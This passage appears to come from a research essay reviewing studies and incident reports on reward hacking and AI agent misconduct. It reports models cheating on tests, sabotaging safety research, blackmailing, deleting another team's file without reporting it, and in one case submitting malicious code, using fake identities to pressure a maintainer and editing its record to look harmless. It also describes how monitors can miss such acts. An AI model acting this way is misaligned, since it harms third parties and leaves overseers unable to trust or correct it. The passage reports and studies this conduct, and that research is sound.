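In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking could have the same effect. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat, and then also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the models in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but the misconduct did not spread to other behaviour.

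Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already had safety training. Their experiment went like this:

1. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that a correct solution would fail.
2. The prompt gave hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run.
3. GRPO rewarded the model for passing the tests. One pass through the problems took only 24 updates.
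4. They then tested the model in other situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned behaviour. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading.

In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually cheated nearly every time, and its conduct in the other situations got worse when the cheating began. In the runs where the model never learned to cheat, its conduct did not get worse in this way. When the researchers changed the prompt to tell the model that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, it cheated but behaved about as well in the other situations as models that had never learned to cheat.

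The runs without cheating show that reward training doesn't by itself remove good conduct. They used the same algorithm, and some used a version of the problems in which cheating was impossible. Changing the prompt left the reward and the cheating in place but altered what the cheating meant, and that was enough to stop bad conduct from spreading to other behaviour. The model seems to have associated cheating with being a bad character, so learning to cheat made it act like one in other ways.

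Jose and Stastny presume that this association comes from pretraining. If they are right, the experiment supports Lazar's premise that language models have moral concepts, and Garriga-Alonso reads Anthropic's result similarly. But the experiment also shows how those concepts can do harm. A language model can generalise from one bad habit to broadly bad behaviour, and here a model with safety training began to do so within 24 updates. The CoastRunners boat could not have generalised from circling the lagoon to blackmail, because it had no concept of cheating.

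*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that earlier training matters. After a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, its misconduct is much worse on some questions than on others. The researchers could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity on the same questions before fine-tuning. The pattern of misconduct therefore depends partly on how the model already represented each question, and not only on the harmful examples.

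It is less certain that the remedy works than that the problem exists. Jose and Stastny note that a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies may hide the misconduct instead of removing it, so that it returns in particular contexts. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary prompts could miss the misconduct.

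Inoculation also has to be part of the training prompt, so Jose and Stastny tried to prepare a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Higher scores on their scale mean worse misalignment.

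The same method worked when it didn't have to overcome an existing association. The researchers wrote other documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model didn't have. After a model was trained on these documents and learned to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Adding an association seems easier than breaking one pretraining has built from hundreds of billions of words or more. Tice and colleagues also found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

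### Rewards that favour neither motive

A model can behave well in training for a good or a bad reason, and the reward may be the same either way. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) sets up this situation with a fictional shipping business, in which the model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. One group of models was first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit.

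The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, a model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time.

This motive was easy to remove. The researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, and charter-following dropped from 90% to 13%. Both versions of the model still knew the charter and endorsed it about equally in conversation, so interviewing them would have revealed little of the difference in their behavior.

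Those examples were demonstrations, so they don't show the effect of rewards. In a further test on a different model, the researchers used cases in which both motives earned the same reward. After training on demonstrations, the model that had read the charter followed it 34 points more often than one that hadn't. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose profit. In some runs with written reasoning, the model quoted the charter to narrow its options, then chose profit anyway.

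Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that reward training can weaken a value a model learned from text. Nothing in the reward favoured breaking the charter. Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite for skills, which reward training preserved better than training on demonstrations did. But the charter was an invented set of shipping rules that appeared in a small amount of the model's training text. Honesty appears throughout human writing, so a model might lose it much more slowly. When the model reasoned in writing, as leading models now do, the charter's influence fell only slightly during reward training.

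The charter experiment also tested whether a model will follow rules it hasn't seen demonstrated. In this part of the study, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised one model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. A developer can't demonstrate good conduct in every situation an agent might meet, so this partial compliance seriously limits what such documents can do.

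### Rewards for good conduct

Developers can also reward the values they want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios and rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of good conduct, including tests in areas the training didn't cover, and the improvement persisted when people or programs tried to make them misbehave. So good conduct, like bad conduct, can spread from narrow training, and reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's values as well as weaken them.

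Byrnes and Hubinger could accept this result, because they are concerned about agents that earn most of their reward from outcomes such as profit, over much longer periods than the 24 updates in Jose and Stastny's experiment or the 256 steps of reward training in one of Baines and colleagues' tests. A company could reward good conduct alongside profit, but the two would sometimes conflict, and evaluators can reward only the conduct they see. An agent trained this way might learn to behave well in general, or only where somebody is likely to check. Asking it about its principles would not be enough to tell which it had learned, since both charter-trained dispatchers gave much the same answers.

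## Cheating and harm in audits and real use of language-model agents

Interviews reveal little about how an agent will behave when it has a hard task and a way to cheat, so researchers also record what agents do. The natural comparison is with conventional agents, which have long been known to cheat. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has collected dozens of cases since 2018, including the CoastRunners boat. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. In another, an agent on a simulated bicycle earned rewards for moving towards a goal and received no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

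Imitation learners can copy a person's actions by relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving agent that can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the human driver brakes, so the agent can predict most of the braking from the light without learning to watch for pedestrians. When the agent drives by itself, the light comes on only if it brakes, so it fails to brake when it should.

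Unlike the robot arm and the driving agent, a language-model agent can often identify its own behavior as wrong. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. METR asked the model ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. On a broader set of software tasks, o3 cheated in under 1% of attempts. METR thought this was mainly because the scoring code usually wasn't visible to the model.

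Palisade Research, another group that tests AI models, told o3 to win at chess against a program it could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. The older o1-preview tried to tamper with it in 36%.

Newer models don't always admit that they have cheated. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results from cybersecurity tests in which it counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and, when asked afterwards, said it was wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

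### Cheating rates from under 1% to over 60%

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Its cheating test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

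| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | **0.8%** |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

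All of these models were pretrained on enormous amounts of human text, so such pretraining isn't enough to make an agent honest. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Any claim about whether language-model agents in general cheat therefore depends mostly on which models were tested. Differences in post-training probably explain much of the range, but ability may matter too. Google's Flash models are its cheaper ones, and a model that can't finish a task honestly has more reason to cheat.

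The lowest cheating rates are still impressive. A reinforcement learner trained on the score in one of these scenarios would probably cheat in nearly every run once it had found a cheat that scored higher than honest work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than 1% of the time, and it is probably too capable to have missed most of the available cheats. Either it has goals besides a high score or it recognised the test.

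The setting can change the rate of cheating as much as the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, and 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected.

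The cheating also carried over to a different problem, which had no record of anyone else's submissions. There, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Language-model agents can learn the rules of a game from very few observations. They seem able to learn to cheat just as quickly, whereas a small network trained from scratch could not learn a cheat by reading about it.

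Cheating is difficult even to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds known loopholes into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The US standards agency NIST, which searched old test records for cheating, warns that its figures show what its tool detected, not how any model truly behaves. UK AISI likewise calls its July figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

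### An attack on a real software project

A low score in a controlled test is reassuring only if the agent behaves the same way when its actions affect real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a case where an agent did not. The institute had asked agents to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

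In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When people publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 combined runs.

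This was close to a test of default alignment, because nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The missing filters don't excuse the model either, since filters block bad actions without making the model want to avoid them. Semafor points out that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, says that it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

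However, the circumstances made bad behaviour more likely. The task was to hack into something, and in several runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

### Whether the model knew that its target was real

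Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers took the compacted summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

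After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked every time, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A false belief about the maintainer therefore can't fully explain the attacks, because the model often attacked even when it could correctly answer that it shouldn't.

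Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Mythos 5 also made poor excuses. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found were all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think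 the motive was probably to finish the task.

They then ran a larger test with 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, which put pressure on the agent to find another way. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't.

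| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
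| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attack because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same attitude might have attacked. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 also attacked far less here than in the replay, where they took over an attack that Mythos 5 had already prepared. An agent that rarely starts an attack may be willing to finish one, much as Vaid's agents copied cheats they might not have tried on their own.

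Some models suspected that the situation was artificial. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would do the same to a real target. The newer Claude models often suspected a test of their alignment, so their low rates may make them look better than they are. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs.

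Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside the institute's investigation in October. Anthropic calls the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. The investigations differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't settle this with their data.

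After earlier tests, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 in the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. But in the institute's simulations, Mythos 5 attempted attacks more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Part of that gap may be artificial, because Opus 4.8 often filled its context window before it could get far. Even so, a general audit can easily miss a failure that appears mainly in long, frustrating tasks.

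### Evidence from developers and users

Developers hold far more records of their agents than outside auditors do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and subagents (agents that work for other agents). Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four cases Anthropic already knew about, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others as severe.

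All four happened during hacking tests run by the same outside partner. A configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet, although it had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The models therefore had a better reason to think their targets were simulated than Mythos 5 had in the institute's test.

Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, compared with 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 in the institute's test. Neither figure measures how often Claude misbehaves. In most of the transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, and the search covered severe incidents, not everyday cheating. In the institute's test, the model had both an opportunity and a strong temptation.

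A search that relies on a language model may also miss some cases. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did in one of the four incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions look justified.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. In a risk report, Anthropic says that one of its models is willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but rates the overall risk as very low. Both companies have better access to their models than anyone else, but also a commercial interest in how the results look.

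The evidence from ordinary use consists mostly of complaints. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported on public websites. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of the reports, destructive actions 17.2% and reward hacking 6.0%. About four-fifths of the incidents caused either no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 121 were severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about an agent that did what they asked, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave.

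It does suggest that tests of reward hacking leave out much of what annoys users. An overeager agent might rewrite ten files when the user asked for a change to one. This need not involve a loophole or bad intent, but the agent still fails to do what the user wanted.

Agents have also seriously misbehaved in ordinary use. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The agent treated a human reviewer as an obstacle, as in the institute's test, but here there was no hacking challenge to suggest that hostile behaviour was part of the job.

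METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases from several sources, including METR's own evaluations. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, the catalogue might be missing cases in which the agent hid the evidence well.

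These records show that language-model agents cheat and sometimes try to harm people, but no equivalent records exist for conventional agents. Krakovna's list also collects known failures and doesn't count the agents that behaved well. A small network trained on Door Key could not attempt Gray Swan's tasks, because it can't read the request. It will never pressure a software maintainer because it lacks the ability, so its harmlessness in this respect doesn't show that it is better aligned.

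A direct comparison would need a task that both kinds of agent can do, with the same loophole open to each. Researchers could build a new game with a lagoon like the one in CoastRunners and tell a language-model agent only that it is in a boat race with points. They would also train a reinforcement learner on the points and an imitator on recordings of people racing, then count how often each agent finished the course.
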